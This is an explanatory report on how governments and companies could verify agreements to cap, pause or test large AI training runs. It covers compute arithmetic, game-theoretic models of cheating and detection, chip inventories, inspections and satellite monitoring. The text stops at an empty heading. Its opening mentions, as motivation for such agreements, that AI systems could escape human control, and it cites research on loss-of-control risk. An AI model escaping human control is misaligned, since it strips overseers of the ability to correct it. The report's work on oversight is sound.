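# Building trust and ordering the steps in agreements to verify large AI training runs

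## What would an agreement on large training runs check, and who would have to trust whom?

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, or a new version of one, from data. The largest runs use tens of thousands of specialised chips for months and have tended to produce the most capable AI systems. Researchers on AI policy argue that governments or AI companies may one day want to limit, pause or attach conditions to such runs, because the resulting systems could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain or could escape human control. Rivals would be unlikely to sign an agreement to do this, or to keep to it, unless each could check on the others.

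As of early December 2026, no agreement for one party to verify another's training runs appears to be in force. Washington and Beijing have got only as far as talks, and their planned mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents to each other was not yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The closest US arrangement is a voluntary accord between the White House and six technology companies. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

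### A training run in numbers

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly runs data through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Running the finished model for users is called inference, and most chips that do inference can also do training.

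The reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed. Analysts often measure the capacity of a data centre (a building that supplies many chips with power, cooling and fast connections to one another) in H100-equivalents. No chip sustains full speed for months, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. The share of full speed it achieves is its utilisation.

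Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that keeps public databases on models and chips, puts the largest run it knows of at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run produced Grok 4, which the US company xAI released in July 2025, and it still headed Epoch's list in September 2026. Suppose that 100,000 H100s did the work at 40% utilisation:

time = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days.

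The 40% is fairly high. For other models, Epoch AI assumes 15 to 35% in the main phase of training and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, a later phase that rewards successful attempts at tasks. At 25%, the same run would take 231 days. However, Epoch AI also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, well under the 347 million in the example. The two Epoch figures are consistent only if the chips averaged about 56% of full speed. Epoch warns of significant uncertainty because xAI's public statements are vague. Such estimates are probably accurate to within a factor of two.

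Even with that much slack, the activity is big enough to leave traces. On Epoch's assumptions about switches, cooling and average load, 100,000 H100s draw nearly 130 megawatts day and night. Epoch estimates that the whole Grok 4 run used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and about 750 million litres of water, and cost $490 million. Operations of this size also require chip shipments, power connections and permits, and Epoch uses satellite images and permit records to find data centres. An assessment listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* in November 2026 put the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

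A developer could use fewer chips for longer, but Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep runs under about nine months. Finishing a run of Grok 4's size in that time would still take some 53,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. A government with military motives might care less about the economics. Frontier runs have been getting longer, and on the trend Epoch AI reports they would reach nine months by around 2027. The sites are growing too. The largest data centre on Epoch's list has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and could repeat the Grok 4 computation in three weeks if it used every chip. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could do 23 GPT-4-sized runs a month, whereas OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4. An inspector could therefore estimate from a building and its power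 supply how much computing a party could do, but would learn much less about what it is doing.

### Why rules take hold of computing power

Most proposals for such agreements start from a compute threshold, a number of FLOP or chips above which a rule applies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, explains why. Advanced AI needs a great deal of computing, and the equipment is bulky enough to find and simple enough to count. Suppliers can withhold chips more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Few firms make the most advanced AI chips, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of them. A threshold also exempts small users, which is a large part of its political appeal.

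Training compute is a second-best measure of danger, as its advocates admit. Scher and Thiergart (2024) wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of more powerful AI. They say that an ideal agreement might restrict dangerous development directly, perhaps by requiring international approval of a reasoned argument that a system is safe, but they fall back on training compute because safety is not well enough understood for that. Size and ability are only loosely linked. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was a very large model, but its release was widely seen as a disappointment, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* An Epoch analyst quoted there believes that OpenAI itself rated the model below a smaller Anthropic one at coding. A fixed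 FLOP threshold also goes out of date as methods improve.

A more practical difficulty is that outsiders often do not know how large a run was. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* explains that when a developer publishes nothing, the size has to be estimated from the hardware, the cost or the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI marks its figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as speculative and puts the run at probably between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a treaty set its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, nobody outside Anthropic could say whether that model exceeded it. Such cases would become more common, since Epoch AI dates the first model above 10²⁶ FLOP to February 2025 and projects about 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

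### A cap, a pause, or tests to pass

The easiest rule to write down is a cap, which forbids any training run above a stated number of FLOP. The Prover must show that it complies with the cap, and the Verifier checks. To do so, the Verifier has to know how much computing went into each model across all data centres, since several can work on one run.

A pause stops large runs for a fixed time or until some condition is met. Data centres keep serving users during the pause, so the agreement has to check whether chips that the Prover says are doing inference are doing only that. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart paper singles this out as a claim that states would need some way to verify.

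The remaining kind of rule requires a model to pass agreed tests before a run continues or a release goes ahead, but sets no limit on size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, gives the example of testing how far a new model would increase access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results pointed to an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to reduce it, and show through further tests that it had done so, before deploying the model at scale. This kind of rule targets the danger more directly than one based on a count of FLOP. It also relies more on the tests, and MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to measure them. A Verifier would also need assurance that the model tested was the model in use.

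An agreement could combine these rules, for instance by requiring tests above one threshold and forbidding runs above a higher one. Baker and colleagues point out that the rules differ more on paper than in how they would be checked, because under nearly all of them the hard part is establishing which models, data and code a party actually used.

### What counts as verification

Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. No method gives certainty, and Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a Verifier might accept.

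Transparency is weaker than verification because it relies on a developer's own declarations, such as published test results or notice to a government that a large run is about to start, and these can be false or incomplete. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that laws and initiatives in the EU, the US and China already include self-reporting, but holds that this does not replace external checks. It describes one way to combine the two, in which the developer gives notice before a large run and the company that rents out the chips confirms the notice before granting access.

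Enforcement comes after verification. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency does the checking and refers apparent breaches to states, mainly through the UN Security Council, and the states decide how to respond. Baker and colleagues use the same division for AI. They add that a party might refuse to cooperate, and that an agreement could count the refusal itself as a violation. The White House accord calls for outside auditors, but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) found that the one-page document states no consequences for a company that ignores it.

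### Four claims to verify

Baker and colleagues confine themselves to "large-scale" computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips over several months. Their scheme starts with declarations. Every organisation that owns or uses that much computing would report in confidence which chips it has and what it does with them, including the models, data and code involved. Verification then breaks down into four subgoals:

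1. Declared uses are described accurately. If the Prover reports that a certain run on certain data produced a certain model, the Verifier establishes that it did.
2. The declared models, data and code have the required properties. An honest declaration can still describe a breach, as when a developer openly lists training data that contains prohibited biological sequences.
3. Known data centres have no undeclared uses. The reported work has to add up to all the computing that the site did.
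4. No hidden data centres exist, and no large scattered stock of chips under one owner that would serve the same purpose.

If all four claims are true, no large-scale use of chips can have broken the rules, because every such use is either declared or undeclared and the list covers both. The structure also shows where a regime is weak. Say the Verifier has a 90% chance of catching a false description, a forbidden property or an undeclared use at a known site, and a 30% chance of finding a hidden one. The regime as a whole is then worth about 30%, since a party that means to cheat will choose the route with the least risk. (Small breaches under several headings could also add up to a large one, and Baker and colleagues would therefore set the threshold for each check below the one for the whole.)

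Checking the third claim requires more precision than one might expect. At the speeds in the worked example, a site with 100,000 H100s reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. Under a cap at that level, the Verifier would have to account for more than 92% of the site's computing over a year to rule out a violation there. At the 700,000-chip site, the figure is nearly 99%.

An agreement would also have to monitor more than the best-known developers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used under half. Ownership is more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding around 71% at that date. This is a good reason to ask for declarations from chip owners as well as from the developers who use the chips.

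### Who has to trust whom

The declarations would contain some of the industry's most valuable secrets, so checking them would itself require some trust in three different relationships.

Distrust is mildest between a developer and its own government. Officials fear that a company will play down risks or cut corners to release first, and Baker and colleagues cite reports that leading developers have fallen short of their safety commitments. The company fears delays, leaks of its trade secrets, and the state using inspections to control it. The same paper warns that careless verification could concentrate information and power. Still, a government has courts and regulators, and MIRI observes that domestic companies tend to be less willing to break the law than a rival state would be to break a treaty. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*,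 describes the current arrangement in the United States as self-regulation.

Two developers have no such authority over each other. Each fears that if it holds back, the other will take the lead, and even well-meaning firms feel this pressure. Each would also hesitate to open its records to an inspector with ties to a competitor, since anyone who copied the weights would have the product. Any checking between them probably has to go through a third party.

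The stakes are highest between governments. A state that holds back alone may fall behind strategically and remain exposed to whatever the other side builds. It fears that the other side will cheat, but it also fears inspection, because even a data centre's location and capacity can reveal something of military interest. Current relations between the United States and China do not help. The United States restricts China's access to high-end chips, and President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and President Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement did not appear in any written statement.

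Under a treaty, the Prover would usually be a government, but companies own most of the chips and models, so the government would need to be able to see what they do in order to vouch for them. If a company broke the rules, the other side would want to know whether the state was behind it. Baker and colleagues suggest that duties to report could help settle this, because a host government should normally notice a violation on its own territory before foreign inspectors do, and staying silent would count as a sign of complicity.

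## Why do rivals need verification and still resist it?

A government that limits its own training runs while a rival continues takes on all the disadvantages of restraint and gets only part of the benefit. Baker and colleagues give the example of an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction if its developer neglected security. If only one state takes care, the danger remains, and that state has weakened its own industry. A state with a lead could stop for a while without being caught up, but not indefinitely. In an illustrative scenario from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a rival that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

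Both governments might prefer joint restraint to a race. But each gains an advantage from a secret training run if the other keeps its word, and falls behind by holding back if the other cheats. Cheating looks better either way, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A promise doesn't change these incentives, and a government that intends to cheat can make one as easily as an honest government can.

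According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, cooperation can survive such incentives only if the parties expect to go on dealing with each other and each can tell when the other has defected, so that it can retaliate. Verification also helps an honest party, which otherwise has no good way to show that it is honest.

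### How likely must detection be?

Count the payoff from keeping the agreement as zero. Undetected cheating gains G, detected cheating loses L, and p is the chance of detection. On average, cheating then yields (1 − p)G − pL. This is negative, and cheating is a bad bet, when

p > G ÷ (G + L).

If G is 3 and L is 1, the chance of detection has to exceed 75%. If the penalty, L, rises to 6, it has to exceed only 33%. Heavier penalties can therefore make up for weaker inspections, provided the cheater believes the other side will impose them. But a government that expected a secret training run to bring lasting military dominance might put G at 30, and the same penalty would then require an 83% chance of detection.

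Past treaties roughly fit this pattern. According to Harack and colleagues, states agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention only after spending decades solving the problem of verification. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought hidden violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. AI may have high strategic value, so governments may well demand considerable certainty that rivals are complying.

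The formula's most serious omission is time. Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance each month of discovering a secret project that takes a year to yield an advantage. Over the year, they have a 72% chance of finding it. But if their government needs three months to respond, a discovery in the last three months comes too late, so the chance of finding it in time falls to 61%. If the project takes only six months, that chance is 27%, too low to deter a cheater even with G at 3 and L at 6. The response window (the time a party has to act after the other starts cheating and before the cheater benefits) therefore matters as much as the overall chance of detection.

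The model also omits false alarms. If inspectors sometimes accuse an honest party and their government punishes that party, complying has an expected value below zero instead of zero, which makes it less attractive. Each side has to estimate the other's G and L, and a government that underestimates how much its rival wants the prize will settle for inspections that are too weak.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

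If the problem is detection, states could solve it by letting inspectors in. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why they seldom do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Arming is expensive, so a deal that spared both sides the cost would leave both better off.
2. A state will keep to such a deal only if the other side is likely enough to discover secret cheating. This sets a minimum level of transparency.
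3. Spies and satellites sometimes provide that level. Where they do not, the state has to open itself to monitoring.
4. Monitoring reveals more than compliance, because the state keeps other secrets in the same places as the weapons that the deal limits.
5. The monitoring side may use what it learns to attack, or to arm more effectively, and cannot credibly promise not to. This sets a maximum level of transparency that the monitored state can safely allow.

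A deal that depends on inspections is possible only if the minimum chance of detection that one state needs is no higher than the maximum its rival can safely accept. Suppose the most intrusive inspections that a state can safely accept give a 60% chance of detection. If G is 3 and L is 1, its rival needs more than 75%, so no deal is possible. If L is 6, any level between 33% and 60% is acceptable to both.

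Coe and Vaynman's mathematical version of the second premise also allows for speed. In each period, a secret arms programme succeeds with probability λ. If it does not succeed, monitoring catches it with probability τ. The programme costs k. W is the cheater's position after success, V is its position if the other side catches and punishes it, and S is the surplus that the deal creates, which the other side can use to reward compliance. If the parties barely discount the future, a deal can hold when

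[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λ(W − V) − k.

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, either because monitoring catches it or because the programme succeeds and reveals the cheating. The right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose S is 10, W − V is 30 and k is negligible. If the programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, monitoring must have at least a 22% chance of catching it in that period. If the chance of success is 20%, the chance of catching it must be at least 50%.

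In the model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect. This assumes that a cooperative state can make itself as transparent as necessary, which is easier to believe of missile factories than of software. The model lets only one side arm, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

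After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed to enter Iraq's presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and question the security office that had concealed its weapons programmes, to be sure that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Saddam Hussein lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, so this access could also have endangered him. The United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspections, and senior US officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. The naval treaties of the same period succeeded without inspectors because nobody could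 build a battleship unnoticed.

Coe and Vaynman chose cases from different periods and with different types of weapon, and calculate that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries. Other scholars see domestic politics as the main obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are hard to satisfy only because the trade-off leads the other side to refuse the inspections the hawks demand. The two explanations are hard to separate because officials who dislike a treaty have a strong incentive to cite security. In the 1980s, Soviet leaders came to believe that their military's objections to inspections had more to do with bureaucracy and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power, and a treaty followed. Governments therefore act on the trade-off as they perceive it, and their perception can change.

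### What could an inspector learn about a training run?

A large data centre is hard to hide, but its chips can switch between permitted and forbidden work, much as an aircraft factory in the 1930s could switch from airliners to bombers. The Verifier therefore has to find out what the chips are doing, which could expose several kinds of secret.

| What an inspector could learn | Which check might expose it | What a rival could do with it |
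|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Testing a model, or confirming that it is the one in use | Run the model without paying to train it |
| Methods, such as training code and model designs | Confirming that a declared run produced a declared model | Train a comparable model with less computing |
| Training data | Searching for forbidden material | Copy data that was costly to collect |
| Customers and their queries | Confirming that chips declared for inference are doing inference | Learn personal, business or government secrets |
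| Military uses | Accounting for every chip, wherever it is | Choose targets, or judge how far the armed forces rely on AI |

Baker and colleagues consider declarations about how a party uses its chips much more sensitive than declarations about which chips it owns, because declarations of use contain the weights and algorithms. They acknowledge that a rival could use a list of sites to pick military targets, but point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They expect armed forces that depend on AI chips to object to revealing the location of every chip, and recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A data centre that serves both the public and an intelligence agency would be a particularly hard case.

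An inspector who learns a developer's training methods also learns how to build what the agreement limits, a problem that was less acute with missiles. A leak would weaken the inspected state and help the inspecting state cheat faster. The state with better methods has more to lose, so it will value secrecy more.

### Proving that something did not happen

A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but Harack and colleagues point out that proving it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of different kinds. A Prover can show inspectors what one research team does, but can hardly show that no other team is doing something else. Caps and pauses depend on such negative claims, because a state complies by not carrying out certain training runs.

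Declarations ease the problem because they contain a limited number of definite claims that inspectors can test and check for contradictions. The finite supply of chips also helps, because the more chips inspectors can account for in permitted work, the fewer remain for anything else.

A small share of unaccounted-for chips can be enough for a violation across a whole country, just as it can at a single large site. If a country has a million H100s and the Verifier accounts for 95% of their capacity, the other 50,000 could still complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 58 days at 40% utilisation. The Verifier also needs a reliable figure for the total, and secret chip production would make that figure too low. Harack and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that money and engineers are limited, so a country that invests heavily in known production has less to spare for a secret plant.

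This burden of proof makes the trade-off with security worse, since every remaining doubt is a reason to ask for access to another building. Some scholars have argued that inspectors could never have proved that Iraq had no banned weapons. Coe and Vaynman disagree, citing the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the 2003 invasion and settled the question at modest cost. However, Iraq's government had already fallen by then, so there was no longer a regime to protect.

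### Could a check answer only yes or no?

One remedy for inspections that reveal too much is to limit what inspectors see. The negotiators of the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty did this. The United States first proposed inspections of any missile site at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later devised a sensor for a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman report that the negotiators knew this narrower system could miss some violations, and that the United States judged it good enough.

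For AI, confidential devices might run the Verifier's tests on the Prover's model and release only the result. A "pass" or "fail" carries at most one bit of information, and the weights of a very large model take up trillions of bits, so nobody could smuggle out much of the model this way. Cryptographers are also developing zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer commits to a set of weights, keeps them secret, and proves that they achieve a stated score on public data. The developer has only a negligible chance of passing the check with a false score or different weights.

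Such proofs are still far from covering a frontier training run. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, rates training as substantially harder to prove than inference because it takes a long time, often involves randomness and is orders of magnitude more complex. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover every step of training, and another type that certifies only the model's final performance and takes no more work as the number of steps grows. The second type would suit a rule about a model's abilities but would be of little use for a cap, because inspectors could not tell from a score how much computing the developer used to reach it. Neither type covers chips that the Prover has not declared.

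The tests themselves can cause disputes. A Prover will want to know what the tests check, in case they reveal something they should not, but Baker and colleagues note that seeing the tests makes them easier to cheat. Scher and Thiergart see a similar tension when inspectors observe tests in person, since the inspectors need enough access to be sure that the developer is testing the right model. Even a yes-or-no answer can give away an entire secret, such as whether a site does military work, so the parties would have to agree on which questions the Verifier may ask. A "fail" result with no supporting detail would probably be hard to act on, because the accused state would deny it and other governments would ask for the evidence that the system was designed to withhold.

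A neutral inspectorate could do the same job as a device, with wide access and permission to report only whether a party complies. Both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that the other side had not infiltrated it, which would be hard after the experience in Iraq. Harack and colleagues still expect workable compromises for most of the agreements they examine. The yes-or-no approach seems a good answer to the fear of losing weights and methods, if engineers can make it reliable, but it helps much less with proving a negative.

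### Do the secrets leak anyway?

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues more bluntly that developers have few secrets left to protect. It uses this point to support whole-lab inspection, in which foreign inspectors would work inside AI companies with read-only access to their records and systems. It claims that inspection would change little because employees already move between companies, publish research and post breakthroughs on internal message boards, and a foreign state could bribe employees or hack the company's systems.

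The argument is sound if its premise is true, and Harack and colleagues accept that an inspection does not reduce security where espionage has already uncovered everything the inspection would. But the commentary does not measure how much rivals obtain, and the answer probably differs from one kind of secret to another. People who know a method can take that knowledge elsewhere, but weights are very large files that few employees need to copy, and research papers do not reveal customers' queries or military work. A thief may also get only part of a method, months late, and be unsure that it works, whereas an inspector with read access would see the current version of almost everything.

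Better security would weaken the argument further, because an inspection gives away more when a developer has kept more secret. A government alarmed enough to negotiate limits on AI would probably be tightening security at the same time. AI Frontiers' commentary anticipates this objection and argues that keeping out a determined state would remain enormously difficult. That may be right, but if so, each government can also use espionage to check the other's compliance and has less need of inspectors.

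A more radical proposal is to disclose the secrets. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed US–China agreement, includes "total research transparency". Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at the model-testing organisation METR, explains that everyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment a researcher can run. Weights and customer data would stay secret, and even the researchers would have no direct access to the weights.

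If methods were public, inspectors could not leak them, so the trade-off between verification and secrecy would largely disappear for methods. Rules would also be easier to check, because researchers at competing companies could see for themselves whether a developer was following them. By contrast, when METR worked on a recent report about the risk of losing control of AI, it had to justify each question to the companies in advance. Lawyers and communications staff went over the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss all the material.

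With publication, companies would lose most of the value of their intellectual property, and the United States would surrender a large part of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence favours the idea but calls it a very tall order, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. Publication would also help anyone who meant to cheat, since a secret project could draw on everything the honest parties had released. It would bring the rivals closer together in ability, which in Gan's model leaves each less time to respond to a breach. It would not rule out unpublished research or make the military uses of AI safer to inspect.

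## What can people, records and satellites check today?

Many checks on large training runs need only people, documents and cameras. How much they reveal depends mainly on how much access the Prover grants. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods on that basis. A state can use five of them without permission from the country it suspects: satellite and other remote images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. The paper calls these national technical means, a term from arms control. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the host's permission. The last two methods, chips that report their location and chips that report forbidden uses, depend on new rules for how manufacturers build chips.

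Such a list makes the categories look more separate than they are. A determined government could stop employees from contacting a foreign authority. Wasil and colleagues propose regular in-person interviews as a remedy, but these need that government's consent. They also think a data centre visit would probably reveal a forbidden training run only if the chips kept logs of their activity.

### Counting the chips

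Scher and Thiergart recommend prioritising chip tracking over searching for secret data centres. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a violator might not need one large building but would still need chips.

The supply chain for AI chips depends on few companies, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary written at MIRI. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants support. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China is developing its own supply chain, so a full count of chips would also need Chinese manufacturers' records.

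An inventory compares what the manufacturers sold with what the Prover declares and what inspectors find. Here is a ledger for an invented country:

| Entry | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Delivered to the country, from manufacturers' sales records | 1,000,000 |
| Re-exported, from customs records | −40,000 |
| Destroyed in front of inspectors | −20,000 |
| **Expected stock** | **940,000** |
| Declared by the Prover | 915,000 |
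| Found by inspectors at declared sites | 905,000 |
| **Unexplained remainder (expected minus found)** | **35,000** |

The Prover never declared 25,000 of the missing chips, and inspectors failed to find another 10,000 that it did declare. The explanation may be innocent, such as clerical errors, chips in transit, discarded broken chips, or many holdings too small to declare. It is also possible that smugglers took the chips abroad, or that the country has a secret data centre. The ledger cannot show which explanation is right, but it does show how serious the gap could be. At 40% utilisation, 35,000 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 83 days, so the gap would be alarming under a cap at that level. Under a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, they would need more than two years, so the Verifier could take its time investigating.

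Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting every one. In the example, about 1.1% of the declared chips are missing, so if inspectors picked 300 serial numbers at random and asked to see those chips, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. Sampling cannot reveal chips that the Prover never declared. Those appear only in the manufacturers' records, so those records need their own check. Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors at a chip factory could work out its maximum output from its floor area or its number of lithography machines.

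The MIRI draft's rules would remove many of the innocent explanations. Within 120 days, each party would submit a register of its chip clusters with the location, type, quantity and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips. Each party would update its register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until it was destroyed under supervision.

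Chips that companies sold before anyone began to keep such accounts are harder to track. Scher and colleagues reject a proposal to track only new chips and let them far outnumber the old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Baker and colleagues also consider existing chips a challenge, but they think authorities could trace many of them after the fact. They cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre processors in 2023. A 1% error in that one company's records for that one year would come to about 40,000 processors, a few thousand more than the whole remainder in the example.

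A government has good tools for tracing old chips on its own territory. It can require owners to report their chips, check distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres, and send the police where it suspects concealment. But the other side has to believe that the government is making a sincere effort. Scher and colleagues propose that international inspectors oversee the search, but acknowledge that this may not be enough if a government deliberately undermines its own effort.

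### Why draw the line at 16 chips?

The MIRI draft would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside declared and monitored facilities. The limit covers chips in one place and chips that work together over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

Scher and colleagues chose the number to fit their limits on training, which are far below the size of current frontier runs. They would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². They assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format that the H100 handles at twice the usual speed. A cluster of 16 chips would then take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. To repeat the Grok 4 run at the speed and utilisation used earlier, it would need

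time = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 7.8 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or about 2,500 years.

Even on MIRI's faster assumptions, it would take about 1,000 years. The line protects another limit in the draft less well, the ban on more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. On the same assumptions, 16 chips would reach that limit in 73 days.

The rule applies to clusters much smaller than any that outsiders could reliably find. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect that it may become quite difficult below 100. Smaller clusters are harder to find partly because they use less electricity. If 100,000 H100s draw 130 megawatts, then 10,000 draw 13 megawatts, which is still conspicuous, but 16 draw about 21 kilowatts, no more than many ordinary businesses.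 Enforcing the rule on clusters that small would depend on sales records, domestic police work and informants. Scher and colleagues accept that their threshold would be challenging to enforce, and chose it partly because a lower one would be even harder. They still think the parties might one day have to lower it to 8.

An agreement that allows larger training runs could set a much higher chip threshold. A thousand H100s would need about 40 years to repeat the Grok 4 run, but only 29 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which MIRI's ban starts. Baker and colleagues' scheme starts at thousands of chips, which avoids most of the difficulty of finding small clusters but leaves more computing unmonitored. The 16-chip threshold seems reasonable only for a regime intended to stop AI progress almost entirely.

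### Visiting data centres

At a declared site, inspectors can count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register and look for signs of tampering. They can leave seals and cameras so that the count stays valid after they go. Scher and Thiergart say states could start doing this immediately if they allowed access. The International Atomic Energy Agency already works this way and has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote. It also checks the design of nuclear plants during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres so that inspectors would know of every room.

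Arms control and domestic regulation offer several models for the timing of inspections. New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, provided for 18 inspections a year in each country. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, and the host may not refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no member has ever used this right. Inspectors can also stay on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American slaughterhouses may not operate unless government inspectors are present.

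A visitor can reliably check that chips are where they should be and whether they are running, but cannot tell by looking whether they are training a model or serving users. Checking whether chips are running matters for a pause, because switching them off is the one form of compliance that a person can confirm by looking. Under the MIRI draft, if inspectors could not verify what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to power them down and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. This could cut off service to millions of users. If the parties want inference to continue, the Verifier has to see either the data passing through the chips or the records of the company using them.

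### Watching from outside

Without permission to enter, a state can still learn a good deal, though each method supplies only part of the picture.

| Method | What it can establish | Access it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and infrared images | That a large, hot building exists or is growing | None | Gives no view of what the computers do |
| Power records | Roughly how much equipment a site runs | Data on the grid, or meters that the host permits | Too coarse for small sites |
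| Customs records | That more chips are entering a region than its declared sites need | Data from trading partners | Misses chips made and used in one country |
| Financial records | Large purchases of AI hardware | Help from banks | Ties money to a buyer, but not to a computation |
| Intelligence | Possibly any kind of violation | None | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Power records give only a rough estimate of how much computation a site has done. Suppose a site drew 130 megawatts for 30 days, which is consistent with running 100,000 H100s. The chips would have done 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 25% utilisation and 1.3 × 10²⁶ at 50%, so the power records alone could not establish whether the site had stayed under a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Wasil and colleagues warn that such measurements may detect only large violations, and call for more research on how to convert energy into FLOP.

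These methods are most useful for deciding where to look next. The IAEA uses satellite images to check what governments have told it and to plan its inspections. A sudden surge in chip imports to a region with few declared data centres would give inspectors a reason to ask questions. Baker and colleagues class satellite images, financial audits and inspections of suspect sites as supplements, because none can verify any of the four claims they consider on its own. They add that avoiding one method may expose a cheater to another. For example, unusual building work requires more contractors, any of whom might talk.

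Baker and colleagues rank national intelligence higher, as a separate layer of verification that could in principle address all four claims and can work without the Prover's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. States with weak intelligence services could rely on the great powers, since the United States would have its own reasons to catch China cheating, as China would to catch the United States. Governments have also accepted this kind of monitoring before. According to Scher, arms treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START authorised national technical means and forbade each party to interfere with the other's. But intelligence agencies have less to look for in AI development than in earlier weapons programmes, because chips and data centres are the only AI inputs with a notable physical presence.

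### People who know

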